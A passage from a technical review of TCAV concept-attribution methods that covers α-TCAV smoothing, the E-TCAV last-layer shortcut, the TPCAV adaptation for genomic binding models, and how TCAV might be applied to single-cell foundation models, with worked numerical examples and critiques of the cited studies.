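Schnoor and colleagues blame the instability on the jump in the count at zero. Their method, α-TCAV, replaces the all-or-nothing vote of each input with a gradual one:

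α-TCAV score = average of Φ(αS(x)) over the class

A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a strongly negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. The parameter α controls how steeply this value rises with sensitivity. As α grows, the score approaches the ordinary TCAV score, and when α is zero, every input counts as a half.

In the earlier worked example with five inputs, changing one sensitivity from 0.04 to −0.04 lowered the TCAV score from 0.6 to 0.4. With α = 1, the same change lowers the α-TCAV score only from 0.522 to 0.515.

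One value of α does not suit a whole class, because the CAV's uncertainty affects some inputs more than others. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard deviation τ(x), the amount by which it would vary if one drew new examples and refitted the CAV. For a difference of means, τ(x) depends only on the spread of the examples along that input's gradient, so it is easy to estimate. The vote becomes Φ(κS(x)/τ(x)), and two values of κ have a special meaning:

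- With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, where "true" means along the average CAV. This assumes normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about the sensitivity.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals that of an average over s runs, each with an equal share of the same budget.

For a single input and five runs, their formulas give these expected values, with standard deviations in brackets:

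| Method | True sensitivity is zero | True sensitivity is τ |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one CAV | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.84 (0.37) |
| TCAV, average of five runs | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.67 (0.21) |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1/2 | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.67 (0.16) |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.76 (0.24) |

Splitting the budget, as Wenkmann and Garreau advise, makes the score more repeatable, but the table shows that it also makes a real influence look weaker. Each of the five CAVs is trained on fewer examples and gets the sign wrong more often, which pulls the average from 0.84 towards 0.5. With 20 runs, the average would be 0.59.

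Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the available samples instead of splitting them across several runs. Assuming normal errors and a known covariance, they prove that α-TCAV can match the expected score of the split runs with no larger variance, both for a single input and for a whole class. When the true sensitivity is zero, the variance is about a third lower.

A larger budget does not make a neutral input's score more stable at either special value of κ, because τ(x) shrinks along with the sensitivity's error and their ratio varies as much as before. With κ = 1, a neutral input's vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples are used to compute the CAV. Keeping α itself fixed would remove this variation, but the vote would no longer be a probability.

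Schnoor and colleagues tested α-TCAV on photographs of birds, using a network with a non-linear final part. They scored ten attributes for ten species using 40, 160 or 400 examples, and redrew the CAV 250 times in each setting. α-TCAV with κ = 1/2 stayed close to the five-run average and varied less than ordinary TCAV, which varied most. The concept rankings hardly changed, so α-TCAV mainly affects how certain a score looks.

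They also compared the votes with the signs from a reference CAV fitted to many more examples. The version with κ = 1 matched the reference best when the reference pooled all the birds. κ = 1/2 was usually better when the reference compared birds with and without the attribute within each species. The two references often differed in how many inputs had a positive sensitivity. A pooled CAV for an attribute partly represents the species that have it, and neither smoothing nor a larger sample removes this error.

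### The last hidden layer as a stand-in

A researcher's choice of layer can change a score as much as drawing a new sample. In ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues found that linear classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer they examined. Scores from a late layer suggested that stripes raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard", but scores from earlier layers suggested that neither class was sensitive to stripes.

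Aslam and colleagues propose E-TCAV, a shortcut that uses a single dot product. It computes the score at the last hidden layer, where the class logit is linear, and uses it as an estimate for the five layers before it. The CAVs are pattern CAVs, which here equal the difference of means.

They tested the shortcut on three image networks and one text network, using five datasets and 28 concepts. Their measure of agreement between two layers is 1 minus the average difference between the TCAV scores. It is 1 when the scores are identical and 0 when one layer gives 0 wherever the other gives 1. For ResNet-50, the agreement with the last hidden layer was:

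| Layers back | Faces | Skin lesions | Synthetic shapes | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

Across the three image networks, 45 of the 60 values were above 0.75, the level Aslam and colleagues treat as good agreement. In the text network, agreement was perfect in all five layers.

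Some of this agreement follows from algebra. In ResNet-50 and Inception V3, the last hidden layer is the last grid of activations averaged over positions. Averaging the grid before or after subtracting the group means gives the same vector, so a difference-of-means CAV computed from the same examples must have the same sign of sensitivity in both places. The first row of the table is therefore weak evidence about whether the network represents concepts similarly in different layers.

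Support vector machines do not have this property. For faces in Inception V3, their agreement between the same two places was only 0.42. Since the rest of the network responds linearly in both, the disagreement must come from the fitted directions.

The evidence from earlier layers is mixed. The tests on everyday photographs covered only stripes, for several animal classes, and an agreement of 0.24 means that most scores were close to the opposite extreme. This fits what Nicolson and colleagues found for stripes in the same kind of network. The third image network, DenseNet-121, had an agreement of 0.20 for faces one layer back, where a non-linear step still comes before the averaging. Aslam and colleagues recommend support vector machines for the everyday photographs because their scores agreed better across layers. But an analyst can find this out only by computing the scores that the shortcut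 is meant to avoid.

A stand-in score can agree well with an earlier layer's score and still lose information. If the earlier layer gives 0.75 because a quarter of the class responds differently, a stand-in score of 1 still counts as an agreement of 0.75, but it no longer shows that difference. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* reports that scores move steadily towards 0 or 1 in later layers, as the rest of the network becomes closer to linear. A higher score near the output therefore doesn't prove that the concept matters more there.

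The shortcut removes all the calculations on class inputs, but Aslam and colleagues found that it reduced running time by only 13–32%. The software still has to run the concept examples and counterexamples through the network and fit the CAVs.

Pattern CAVs also reduced the spread of scores between refits in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. For skin lesions in ResNet-50, the average standard deviation fell from 0.27 to 0.11. But a score can be stable even when the CAV points in the wrong direction. In the face dataset, over 99% of blond people wear no necktie, and the necktie concept scored 1 for the class "not blond" in every layer. A CAV that had learned dark hair from the necktie examples would give the same score, though Aslam and colleagues take the score as a sign that the CAV found the right direction.

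E-TCAV is reasonable for a quick check of the final linear step, where its result is exact for the chosen CAV. For a claim about the whole network, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* and Nicolson and colleagues both recommend testing several layers. At least some of these layers should have non-linear steps after them, so that the response can differ between inputs. In the GoogLeNet tests in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, six of seven concepts kept the same direction of influence in every layer examined, so a concept that changes direction is worth examining before averaging its scores.

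## How TCAV was changed for genomic models

Laboratory work has established which short DNA sequences many proteins bind, so analysts working with genomic models often know in advance whether a concept should raise a prediction. They can use this knowledge to check TCAV's results, which is rarely possible with image classifiers. In *TPCAV*, Yang and Mahony (2026) applied TCAV to models that predict protein binding and found that it sometimes got the direction of a concept's influence wrong. They named their modified version Testing with PCA-projected Concept Activation Vectors (TPCAV), after principal component analysis (PCA).

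They present their work as the first use of concept attribution to interpret genomic deep learning models. That claim is best limited to post-hoc methods, because *Automated Genomic Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models for Medical Robotics* (2025) had already described a DNA model that learns its concepts during training, guided by sequence statistics such as the share of G and C bases.

### Motifs and binding models

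A transcription factor is a protein that binds DNA and helps switch genes on or off. Most transcription factors recognise a short pattern of bases, called a motif. The pattern allows some variation, so biologists describe it with a position weight matrix, a table of how often each of the four bases occurs at each position. CTCF, a much-studied transcription factor, can bend DNA into loops, as explained in *DARDN*, a study of CTCF binding in cancer. CTCF binding is associated with the CTCF motif in all cell types.

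Yang and Mahony trained a separate network for each factor in two human cell lines, HepG2 (from a liver cancer) and H1-hESC (embryonic stem cells). Each network takes 1,024 bases as input and predicts whether the factor binds within the central 256. The input is one-hot encoded, with each base represented by four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Convolutional layers and a transformer layer process the sequence, and a linear layer computes the logit.

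To make a motif concept, the researchers took 5,000 random stretches of the genome and inserted copies of the motif into each one. They sampled each copy from the motif's position weight matrix and placed the copies in either orientation, without overlaps. For these networks, each motif had three concept sets, with 12, 24 or 36 copies per sequence. The counterexamples were random DNA without the insertions, so the two sets differ in little except the motif. However, the examples don't look like real binding sites. With 36 copies, a 15-base motif fills more than half the sequence.

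Other concepts came from annotated regions of the genome. Yang and Mahony used the RepeatMasker database to collect 5,000 examples of each class of repeats, which are sequences that occur many times in the genome. For open chromatin, which is loosely packed DNA that proteins can access, they took accessibility signals measured in 5,000 regions and paired each with the DNA sequence of a random region. This pairing prevents the CAV from picking up sequence features that usually accompany accessibility.

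### Units that disagree about the same motif

Plain TCAV gave most transcription factors' motifs a positive influence on the predicted binding of those factors, as expected. But it wrongly gave the CTCF motif a negative influence on predicted CTCF binding in HepG2 cells, and the NANOG motif a negative influence on predicted NANOG binding in H1-hESC cells.

When Yang and Mahony examined the CTCF network, they found that several units in the layer responded to the motif, some raising the prediction and others lowering it. The network still handled the motif correctly because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones.

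They illustrate the problem with five units that all detect the motif of the factor FOXA1 and have output weights of +10, +8, +3, +1 and −5. If the motif raises every activation by 1, the logit rises by 17. A linear classifier looking for the motif never sees the output weights, however. It can use any of the five units, and if it relies mainly on the fifth, the CAV points in a direction that lowers the logit. Suppose the classifier's weights are (1, 1, 1, 1, 5). The sensitivity, before scaling the CAV to length 1, is then

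10 + 8 + 3 + 1 − 5 × 5 = −3

The classifier may detect the motif perfectly and still give it the wrong sign, as in the earlier example with shared noise.

Another possible explanation lies in the training data. About a third of the negative examples were regions next to binding sites, where a motif may lie off-centre, so a network could learn to treat motifs near the edges as evidence against binding. The inserted copies were scattered across the whole window, including near the edges. However, Yang and Mahony also placed four copies of each motif in one 128-base segment at a time, and could detect even the top motifs only around the centre. Motifs near the edges therefore seem to have little effect on this layer.

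### The steps of TPCAV

TPCAV adds three operations before fitting the classifier. It starts by standardising the activations a, using each activation's mean μ and standard deviation σ in a small sample, typically 10 examples per concept:

s = (a − μ) / σ

It then rotates the standardised activations. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the sample varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. With these directions as the columns of a matrix V, the new coordinates are

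p = Vᵀs

The coordinates in p are uncorrelated in the sample. A sample with fewer examples than the layer has activations cannot supply enough directions to describe every activation, so TPCAV also keeps the residual, the part that the principal components miss:

r = s − Vp

The software joins p and r into one list, z, and fits a linear support vector machine with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The classifier's weight vector w is the CAV. Because p and r together preserve all the information in s, the network can continue from z and produce the same output as before.

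TPCAV also replaces the gradient with quantities from DeepLIFT, an attribution method introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference input. Its multiplier for a non-linear unit is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. If the input to a rectified linear unit is −1 for the reference and 3 for the example, the output changes from 0 to 3 and the multiplier is 3/4, whereas the gradient at 3 is 1. Yang and Mahony use 10 random genomic regions as references and average the results.

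For each test region, TPCAV multiplies three numbers per coordinate and adds up the products:

S = Σⱼ Mⱼ |zⱼ − zⱼ⁰| wⱼ

Here Mⱼ is the DeepLIFT multiplier, zⱼ⁰ is the coordinate for the reference region, and wⱼ is the classifier's weight. DeepLIFT normally uses the signed difference between input and reference. Yang and Mahony take the absolute value so that the classifier's boundary determines the sign of the result. As in TCAV, the score depends on how many inputs have a positive S and how many have a negative S.

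### Which step can correct the sign?

With TPCAV, every factor's own motif had a positive influence, including those of CTCF and NANOG. Yang and Mahony attribute this to the rotation, because it removes the correlations between units. They do not test standardisation, rotation and the absolute difference separately, so the explanation that follows is reasoned from the formulas rather than from experiments.

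A rotation cannot correct the sign by itself. Let R be a rotation that turns a into Ra. For any classifier weights u, (Ru)·(Ra) equals u·a, and Ru is as long as u. Every classifier for the original activations therefore has a counterpart with the same predictions and the same L2 penalty, and the best weights change from u to Ru. The gradient g changes to Rg in the same way, so the sensitivity is

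(Rg) · (Ru) = g · u

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proves that L2-penalised logistic regression makes the same predictions after a rotation, and lists support vector machines as another method with this property. Keeping the residual doesn't change the result, because p and r together preserve lengths and angles. Ng adds that a method using PCA loses the property if the features are first rescaled to the same variance, as they are in TPCAV.

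Standardisation can correct the sign of the sensitivity when units differ in scale. Suppose the FOXA1 motif raises the first four activations by 1 but the fifth by only 0.2, and the noise in each unit is proportional to its response. The motif's true effect on the logit is 22 − 5 × 0.2 = 21. Logistic regression without a penalty gives the fifth unit five times the weight of the others because its scale is smaller, which again produces a sensitivity of −3. If the standard deviation is 1 for the first four activations and 0.2 for the fifth, standardising changes the fifth output weight from −5 to −1. The classifier then weights all five units equally, and the sensitivity is 10 + 8 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 21.

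Experiments on images support this part of the argument. Pahde and colleagues found that scaling the activations brought classifier CAVs closer to the true concept direction in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, although pattern CAVs were still closer. Scaling each unit separately does not remove noise that several units share. In the earlier example with a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n, if half the inputs contain the concept and the noise has variance 1, standardising changes the effective direction only from (1, −1) to (1.25, −1), so the sensitivity of h = a₁ + 2a₂ is still negative.

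The absolute difference can change the sign even after standardisation, and here the rotation matters. seqcode's *TPCAV* code runs the network forward from the rotated activations and the residual, so TPCAV takes the differences in the rotated coordinates. Suppose the five FOXA1 units are already standardised, with the original output weights, but the classifier still gives the fifth the most weight, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 5). If the units are equally correlated, the first principal component weights them all equally. The output weights add up to 17 and the classifier's to 9, so this component contributes 17 × 9 / 5 = 30.6 to the sensitivity. The other components contribute −33.6, so the total is −3, as it was before the rotation.

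TPCAV multiplies each contribution by the distance between the test region and the reference along that component. Regions that bind FOXA1 tend to activate all five units together, so they probably differ from random DNA most along the first component. If the distance is 2 along the first component and 1 along each of the others, the total for the same classifier becomes 61.2 − 33.6 = 27.6, which now has the correct sign.

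Once the formula includes a difference, it also needs the absolute value to give a well-defined answer. The direction of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing it changes the signs of Mⱼ, wⱼ and the difference. The product of all three would therefore change sign too, but it stays the same if the absolute value of the difference is used.

S now measures the response to a step along a new direction, with entries |zⱼ − zⱼ⁰|wⱼ, instead of along the CAV. This direction varies between test regions. It gives more weight to the components in which bound regions usually differ from random DNA, and the model has learned to associate those differences with binding. The weighting may therefore hide a real negative influence along a less prominent component.

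Replacing gradients with DeepLIFT multipliers cannot explain the correction. In these models, only a linear layer follows the layer that Yang and Mahony tested. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) points out that the DeepLIFT multiplier for a linear operation is the weight, which is also the gradient. An ordinary CAV therefore gives every input the same sensitivity at such a layer. TPCAV's values can differ between inputs, but this is because the inputs are at different distances from the references, not because the network responds to them differently.

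Testing each change separately would show which one matters. This would require a precise definition of the unmodified method, because Yang and Mahony describe TCAV itself as multiplying the CAV by attribution scores, which may already include a difference from a reference. A different order of operations is also worth testing. If the software rotated the activations and then scaled every principal component to the same variance, an unpenalised least-squares classifier would give the same signs as a pattern CAV, which also removes shared noise.

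A more direct check is to run the same DNA through the network with and without the inserted motif and see whether the logit rises. Such checks matter because the evidence for the correction is mainly that it fixed two wrong signs in the models that had prompted the change. *Position* (2026) argues that research on genomic models must move beyond anecdotal evaluation of interpretability methods. Retraining the networks would also help. In *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations*, a study of heart recordings, a significant concept association reversed direction when the researchers retrained the same architecture from a different random start. Only three of nine combinations of concept and depth replicated consistently across five trained models.

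### Agreement with an established method

TF-MoDISco is the most widely used method for finding the motifs that a DNA model has learned. It collects short stretches of DNA with high attribution scores and groups similar ones into motifs. To compare it with TPCAV, Yang and Mahony ranked motifs by how easily a linear classifier could detect them in the network. They calculated the classifier's F-score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true examples found), for increasing numbers of inserted copies of each motif, and took the area under the resulting curve. They then used a regression to remove the part of this area that the motif's G and C content could explain.

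In most models, the factor's own motif ranked among the top three by this measure, and TF-MoDISco also usually placed it among its top three patterns. One exception was the network for the factor MAX in HepG2, where the matching motif came sixth. In the exceptions, the top motifs often belonged to factors specific to the cell line or were rich in G and C. Yang and Mahony suggest that the models may partly rely on these features. The ranking can't establish this, because it measures how detectable a motif is, not how much it affects the prediction.

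The two methods differed on the direction of influence. TF-MoDISco found the CTCF motif as both the strongest positive and the strongest negative pattern in both cell lines, with similar results for FOXA1, FOXA2 and JUND in HepG2. TPCAV gave all the top motifs positive scores. Yang and Mahony consider a single score less ambiguous, but think the negative patterns may come from redundant copies of a motif or from the DNA beside it. If so, TF-MoDISco has found a real property of the network that the TPCAV score averages out. TF-MoDISco can also discover unknown motifs, whereas TPCAV tests only the ones it is given.

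TPCAV was applied to repeats, which cannot be detected just by finding one motif. Across the models, the most frequently detected class was low-complexity DNA rich in G and C, which often lies in open chromatin. The only other consistently detectable class was runs of T bases, which positively influenced FOXA1 predictions in HepG2. This result is plausible because earlier experiments had shown that FOXA1 and related factors prefer such runs.

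### Foundation models and accessibility data

TF-MoDISco requires one-hot input, but many DNA foundation models read tokens that cover several bases. TPCAV needs only examples in a format the model accepts. The PyPI page for the authors' *TPCAV* software suggests that the method could also suit transcriptomics, the study of RNA in cells, given appropriate concept sets.

Yang and Mahony fine-tuned the foundation model DNABERT-2 to recognise FOXA1 binding sites in the lung cancer cell line A549, reaching an F-score of 0.86. The motifs of FOXA1 and JUND were among the top concepts, and both had a strong positive influence. JUND belongs to the AP-1 family of transcription factors, and an earlier study had found that FOXA1 binding in these cells depends strongly on AP-1.

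DNABERT-2 was also compared with two other foundation models, Nucleotide Transformer and HyenaDNA, without fine-tuning. Linear classifiers were used to detect motifs inserted 3, 6 or 12 times into 512-base sequences. DNABERT-2 had the best F-scores for every number of insertions. The motifs it missed tended to be short and unspecific, while the other two models missed a broader range. Larger versions of HyenaDNA did little better than smaller ones, so the number of parameters does not explain the gap.

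This comparison uses only the classifier part of TPCAV. Without a binding prediction, there is no logit for a motif to influence, so the comparison ranks the models only by how well a linear classifier can detect motifs from their activations. Yang and Mahony acknowledge that this ranking may not match performance after fine-tuning.

They next studied maxATAC, which takes DNA and a measurement of its accessibility as input. They examined one network for the transcription factor ATF2, tested in the blood cell line GM12878, and one for RUNX1, tested in the leukaemia cell line K562. In both, the open-chromatin concept from the matching cell line was the most detectable. For RUNX1, open chromatin and the factor's own motif both had a positive influence.

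Concepts rich in G and C generally had a positive influence in the DNA-only models but a negative one in both maxATAC networks. Yang and Mahony propose that DNA-only models use G and C content as a stand-in for accessibility, which is no longer useful once a model receives accessibility data directly. The explanation fits the results, but the two groups of models also differ in architecture, transcription factors and cell lines. Training the same network with and without accessibility data would be a fairer test.

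Entangled concepts also make the result harder to interpret. In the ATF2 network, the CAV for a G- and C-rich motif was close to the CAV for open chromatin, so their scores may not represent separate influences. This is a general weakness of CAV scores, which *ICON decomposition* (2026) also points out.

### Influence and use in BPNet

BPNet predicts the binding of four factors, Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and Nanog, in mouse embryonic stem cells. For each factor, one output predicts the amount of binding in a region and another predicts the profile of that binding along the DNA. All eight outputs share earlier layers, so Yang and Mahony could fit one CAV per concept at the last shared layer and compare that concept's influence across outputs.

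For the amount of binding, the motifs mostly influenced the expected factors. For example, Sox motifs had a positive influence on Sox2 and Nanog, and Klf4 motifs were most active for Klf4. Two classes of short repeat, SINE B1 and B2, had a positive influence only on Klf4. More motifs had a positive influence on the profile outputs, perhaps because profiles are noisier and the model has to use a wider range of sequence features to predict them.

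A positive influence does not mean that a model uses the concept at many binding sites. Yang and Mahony therefore developed concept-specific attribution maps, which show how much of a prediction passes through a chosen set of CAVs and which bases it comes from. An orthonormal basis Q of the space that the CAVs span divides the activations into two parts:

z_concept = QQᵀz

z_rest = z − z_concept

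DeepLIFT then works backwards from the prediction to the DNA, with the multipliers of z_rest set to zero so that only contributions along the chosen CAVs reach the input.

A concept can have the same influence in two regions even though the model uses it in only one. Suppose a linear output has weights (2, −1) on two coordinates and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). The concept's influence, measured as the sensitivity along the CAV, is then 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 for every input. If one region differs from its reference by (3, 1), the output changes by 5. The difference extends 3 units along the CAV, so the concept contributes 3 of that 5. If another region differs from its reference by (0.6, −0.8), the output changes by 2, but the concept contributes nothing because the difference is perpendicular to the CAV.

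In BPNet, the Sox motif contributed most across the Nanog binding sites. A motif concept associated with Nanog itself did not contribute markedly more than others, although related concepts had a positive influence. For the other three factors, the largest contribution generally came from the factor's own motif.

Yang and Mahony also ranked binding sites by the total contribution of a motif. The top sites typically contained several copies of the motif at regular intervals, each contributing a similar amount, which partly agrees with what BPNet's developers had reported. They also compared the top and bottom 3,000 sites for each factor. Nanog sites with the largest Sox motif contribution tended to be farther from the starts of genes, while Klf4 sites with the largest Klf4 motif contribution tended to be closer. The top and bottom sites were also near genes with different functions. For Nanog,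 these included histone methylation for the top sites and RNA processing for the bottom sites.

These differences suggest that the rankings separate biologically distinct groups of sites, but laboratory experiments would have to test whether the motif causes them. The maps also depend on the CAV. If the classifier relied on the wrong unit, the map traces that unit's contribution back to the DNA, and if two motifs have similar CAVs, their maps count some of the same contribution twice.

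*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) addresses redundancy by searching for groups of units that encode a predictive concept, instead of fitting one direction through all units. Its statistical procedure controls error across the many groups it tests. Attribution maps then show which motifs the units detect. In a convolutional model of chromatin accessibility, the concepts it found matched known regulatory motifs.

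## How TCAV is carried over to single-cell data

The mathematics of TCAV stays the same when the input is a cell's gene expression, but the examples, activations and outputs change. Suppose a laboratory has a classifier, built on a single-cell foundation model, that labels blood cells as "diseased" or "healthy". The laboratory wants to know whether the "diseased" logit is sensitive to an interferon response.

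The concept cells could come from a real experiment, although the classifier and its results are invented. *Joint modeling of cellular heterogeneity and condition effects with scPCA* describes public data on blood cells from eight lupus patients. Of these cells, 12,138 were treated with the signaling protein interferon-beta for six hours and 12,167 were left untreated. The largest axis of variation in the data separates lymphoid cells, such as T cells, from myeloid cells, such as monocytes, and the second largest separates treated from untreated cells.

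The laboratory would proceed as follows:

1. Choose concept cells and counterexamples. Random photographs work for images because, as Nicolson and colleagues specify, they resemble the network's usual inputs. Random cells from an atlas would differ from treated blood cells in tissue and donor too, so the laboratory uses untreated blood cells from the same donors.
2. Run both sets through the model and record one list of activations per cell. Every picture fills the same grid, but the genes in the input differ from cell to cell.
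3. Fit the CAV. There are thousands of examples instead of a few dozen, but they come from only eight people.
4. Differentiate an output with respect to the activations. An image classifier already has class logits, whereas a foundation model needs an added classifier unless the output is the predicted expression of a gene.
5. Count the positive sensitivities among diseased cells, separately for each cell type and patient.
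6. Check what the CAV represents, without being able to judge the examples by eye.

*Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) describes two methods that suit the last step. One computes the share of cells with each label, such as a tissue, patient or cell type, among those in which a concept is active. If most of the cells furthest along the interferon CAV came from one patient, the CAV might represent that patient. The other changes genes in the input and measures how much the concept's activation changes. For an interferon CAV, the genes with the largest effect should include known interferon-response genes.

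### Four kinds of concept set

| Concept set | What the direction represents | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cells | Whatever separates cells that annotators labelled differently | The class may rest on the same marker genes |
| Cells with a high gene-set score | High measured expression of those genes | Sequencing depth; genes that also define the class |
| Treated against untreated cells | The effect of one treatment at one dose and time | Differences in batch or cell type |
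| Cells with artificially raised counts | The model's response to an edited input | Cells that could not exist |

The easiest way to define concepts is to use the labels that atlases already contain. A direction fitted to "activated" and "resting" T cells represents the annotators' criteria, which are usually a few marker genes. If the classifier learned its classes from annotations based on the same markers, a high TCAV score only reflects how the classes were defined.

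Disease labels are even less specific. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) uses logistic regression to find a direction that separates diseased from control cells in a 768-dimensional embedding. Such a direction can include anything that differs between patients and controls. The paper therefore tests whether the direction still works with another measurement technology and in another disease of the heart muscle. This test is useful because a direction that mainly represented one laboratory's procedures should fail it.

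A gene-set score, such as the average normalised expression of 20 interferon-response genes, requires no annotators or experiment, but it depends on sequencing depth. Suppose each of the 20 genes accounts for 1 in 5,000 of a cell's RNA molecules, and the machine detects molecules at random. A sample of 1,000 molecules then includes a given gene with probability 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, and a sample of 10,000 includes it with probability 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. On average, the smaller sample includes about 4 of the genes and the larger sample about 17.

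The standard normalisation doesn't remove the difference. With a multiplier of 10,000 and 1 added before the natural logarithm, the expected score is 0.45 for the shallow cell and 0.98 for the deep one, so the highest-scoring cells may just be the most deeply sequenced. High accuracy from a linear classifier also means little, because the genes are part of the model's input and a gene-set concept therefore tends to be easy to detect.

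Splitting the score into "high" and "low" also loses information. Guide Labs' *single cell concept bottleneck generative models*, a company's account of its own method, points out that many single-cell concepts, such as dose or pathway score, are continuous. A pattern CAV can use the score itself as a graded label.

Treated and untreated cells give the best-defined concept, because an experimenter decided which cells received interferon. But the concept's direction represents only the response to one protein after six hours in cells outside the body, and it depends on the mix of cell types. According to *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, immune cell types respond to interferon-beta in a shared direction but by different amounts.

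A difference in cell-type proportions between the two sets can contribute almost as much to the CAV as the treatment. Suppose myeloid cells lie 10 units from lymphoid cells in activation space and interferon moves a cell by 3 units. If 60% of the treated cells and 40% of the untreated cells are myeloid, the difference of means includes 2 units from cell type and 3 from interferon.

The fourth approach takes untreated cells and raises their counts for a set of genes, much as Yang and Mahony inserted motifs into DNA. The unedited copies serve as counterexamples, so the two sets match exactly in donor, batch and cell type. *Single-cell foundation models*, a review, describes a similar way to imitate the knockout or overexpression of genes by changing their values or ranks in the input. *Biologically informed variational autoencoders allow predictive modeling of genetic and drug-induced perturbations*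 raised the expression of 717 genes in untreated T cells and compared the result with real interferon-treated cells. The 717 genes were chosen partly because they rise in the treated cells, so some of the agreement came from that choice.

An edited cell may not resemble any real cell, because a real interferon response involves many coordinated changes, including some in genes outside the chosen set. The edit also changes the model's input for other genes. Adding 10 molecules for each of 20 genes to a cell with 2,000 molecules raises the total to 2,200, so normalisation lowers the scaled value of every other gene by 9%. In Geneformer's ranked list, moving a gene up pushes others down. In scGPT, genes that enter the top bin displace others from it.

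The laboratory can check whether edited cells move in the same direction in the embedding as cells altered by experiment. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* makes this comparison for single genes. It masks the block of 64 genes around a target gene in control cells, records the average shift in the embedding, and computes the cosine similarity between this shift and the one measured when CRISPR alters the gene in real cells. Masking a random block provides the baseline. In the interferon case, the laboratory would compare the CAV from edited cells with the CAV from treated cells. Agreement would be good evidence, because the CAV from treated cells could reflect a batch effect and the CAV from edited cells could reflect unrealistic edits, but neither problem would affect both.

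### Choosing the output

TCAV can use any scalar output that is differentiable with respect to the chosen layer's activations. *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing*, a survey, divides the uses of transformers into cell-level tasks, such as identifying a cell's type, and gene-level tasks, which concern genes and their relationships. The outputs chosen for TCAV fall into the same two groups.

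A cell-type or disease logit is a cell-level output, and its sensitivities describe the fine-tuned classifier, not the foundation model alone. If the added classifier is a single linear layer, every cell has the same sensitivity at the cell embedding, so the laboratory should also test earlier layers.

Predicted expression requires no added classifier. Bjerregaard, Prada-Luengo and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Single-Cell Models Already Know About Perturbations?*, use it in a procedure close to TCAV. Their models are variational autoencoders. In these networks, an encoder compresses a cell's expression into a short list of latent variables, and a decoder turns that list back into predicted expression. They took a public model called scVI, which others had trained on about 5.7 million mouse cells, and calculated the average shift a from healthy to diabetic pancreas cells in its 50 latent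 variables. Each gene i then received the score

sᵢ = average over cells of [∇yᵢ(z) · a / (|∇yᵢ(z)| |a|)]

where yᵢ(z) is the predicted expression of gene i for a cell with latent variables z. The vector a is a difference-of-means CAV before scaling, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient. TCAV would count how many of these cosines are positive. Bjerregaard and colleagues averaged them and ranked the genes instead.

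In beta cells, the gradient of the insulin gene *Ins1* pointed from diabetic cells towards healthy ones, and in alpha cells the gradient of the glucagon gene *Gcg* pointed the other way, both in agreement with known biology. The 200 genes with the largest absolute scores were significantly enriched for genes from several known pathways, whereas a ranking by average expression produced no significant enrichment. But the healthy and diabetic cells came from different mice, so the axis may include differences between animals or laboratories as well as the disease.

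In the same paper, Bjerregaard and colleagues added an output for a treatment to an autoencoder. They trained it on mouse muscle cells, and the added output predicted whether a toxin had injured the tissue. With labels for only 10% of the training data, it classified 99.0% of the test cells correctly. They split the data by cell, so the training and test sets probably shared animals, and accuracy on new animals could be lower.

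When the output is a gene's expression, that gene should not define the concept. If the concept cells are those with high expression of *ISG15*, a gene that interferon switches on, the predicted expression of *ISG15* will rise along the CAV almost by definition. In transformers, the same gene can also occupy different positions in different cells. Captum accepts a separate target index for each input, so the analyst can specify the gene's position in each cell.

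The analyst must also choose which cells to use when measuring the sensitivities. Bjerregaard and colleagues note that their score can use only healthy cells or only diseased ones. The standard TCAV score for "diseased" uses diseased cells, so it measures whether more interferon response would raise the "diseased" logit further. Healthy cells are the better choice if the laboratory wants to know whether an interferon response would push a healthy cell towards a "diseased" prediction.

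### One list of activations per cell

Kim and colleagues could flatten a convolutional layer's activations into one long list because each position in the grid corresponds to the same part of every picture. A transformer for cells instead has a separate list of activations for each gene. In scGPT, each list has 512 activations, so a cell with 1,200 genes in its input has 614,400 activations in one layer. Flattening them would align unrelated genes, since the tenth gene in one cell's input may not be the tenth in another's.

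The simplest alternative is to use the cell token, if the model has one. In scGPT, the CAV then has 512 entries, and the usual formula gives the gradient with respect to the token. In layers before the last, the gene tokens also carry information to the output, so a sensitivity computed by moving only the cell token omits whatever part of the interferon response the gene tokens still hold.

The other option is to average over the genes. In Geneformer's final layer this average is the cell embedding, so its gradient is available directly. In earlier layers the network never computes the average. An analyst can still take a small step εv in the activations of every gene at once, which moves the average by εv. If gᵢ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations of gene i, a cell with n genes has the sensitivity

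S(x) = g₁ · v + g₂ · v + … + gₙ · v

For three genes with products of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the sensitivity is their sum, 0.4. This formula is an inference from the definition of a directional derivative and is untested on single-cell models.

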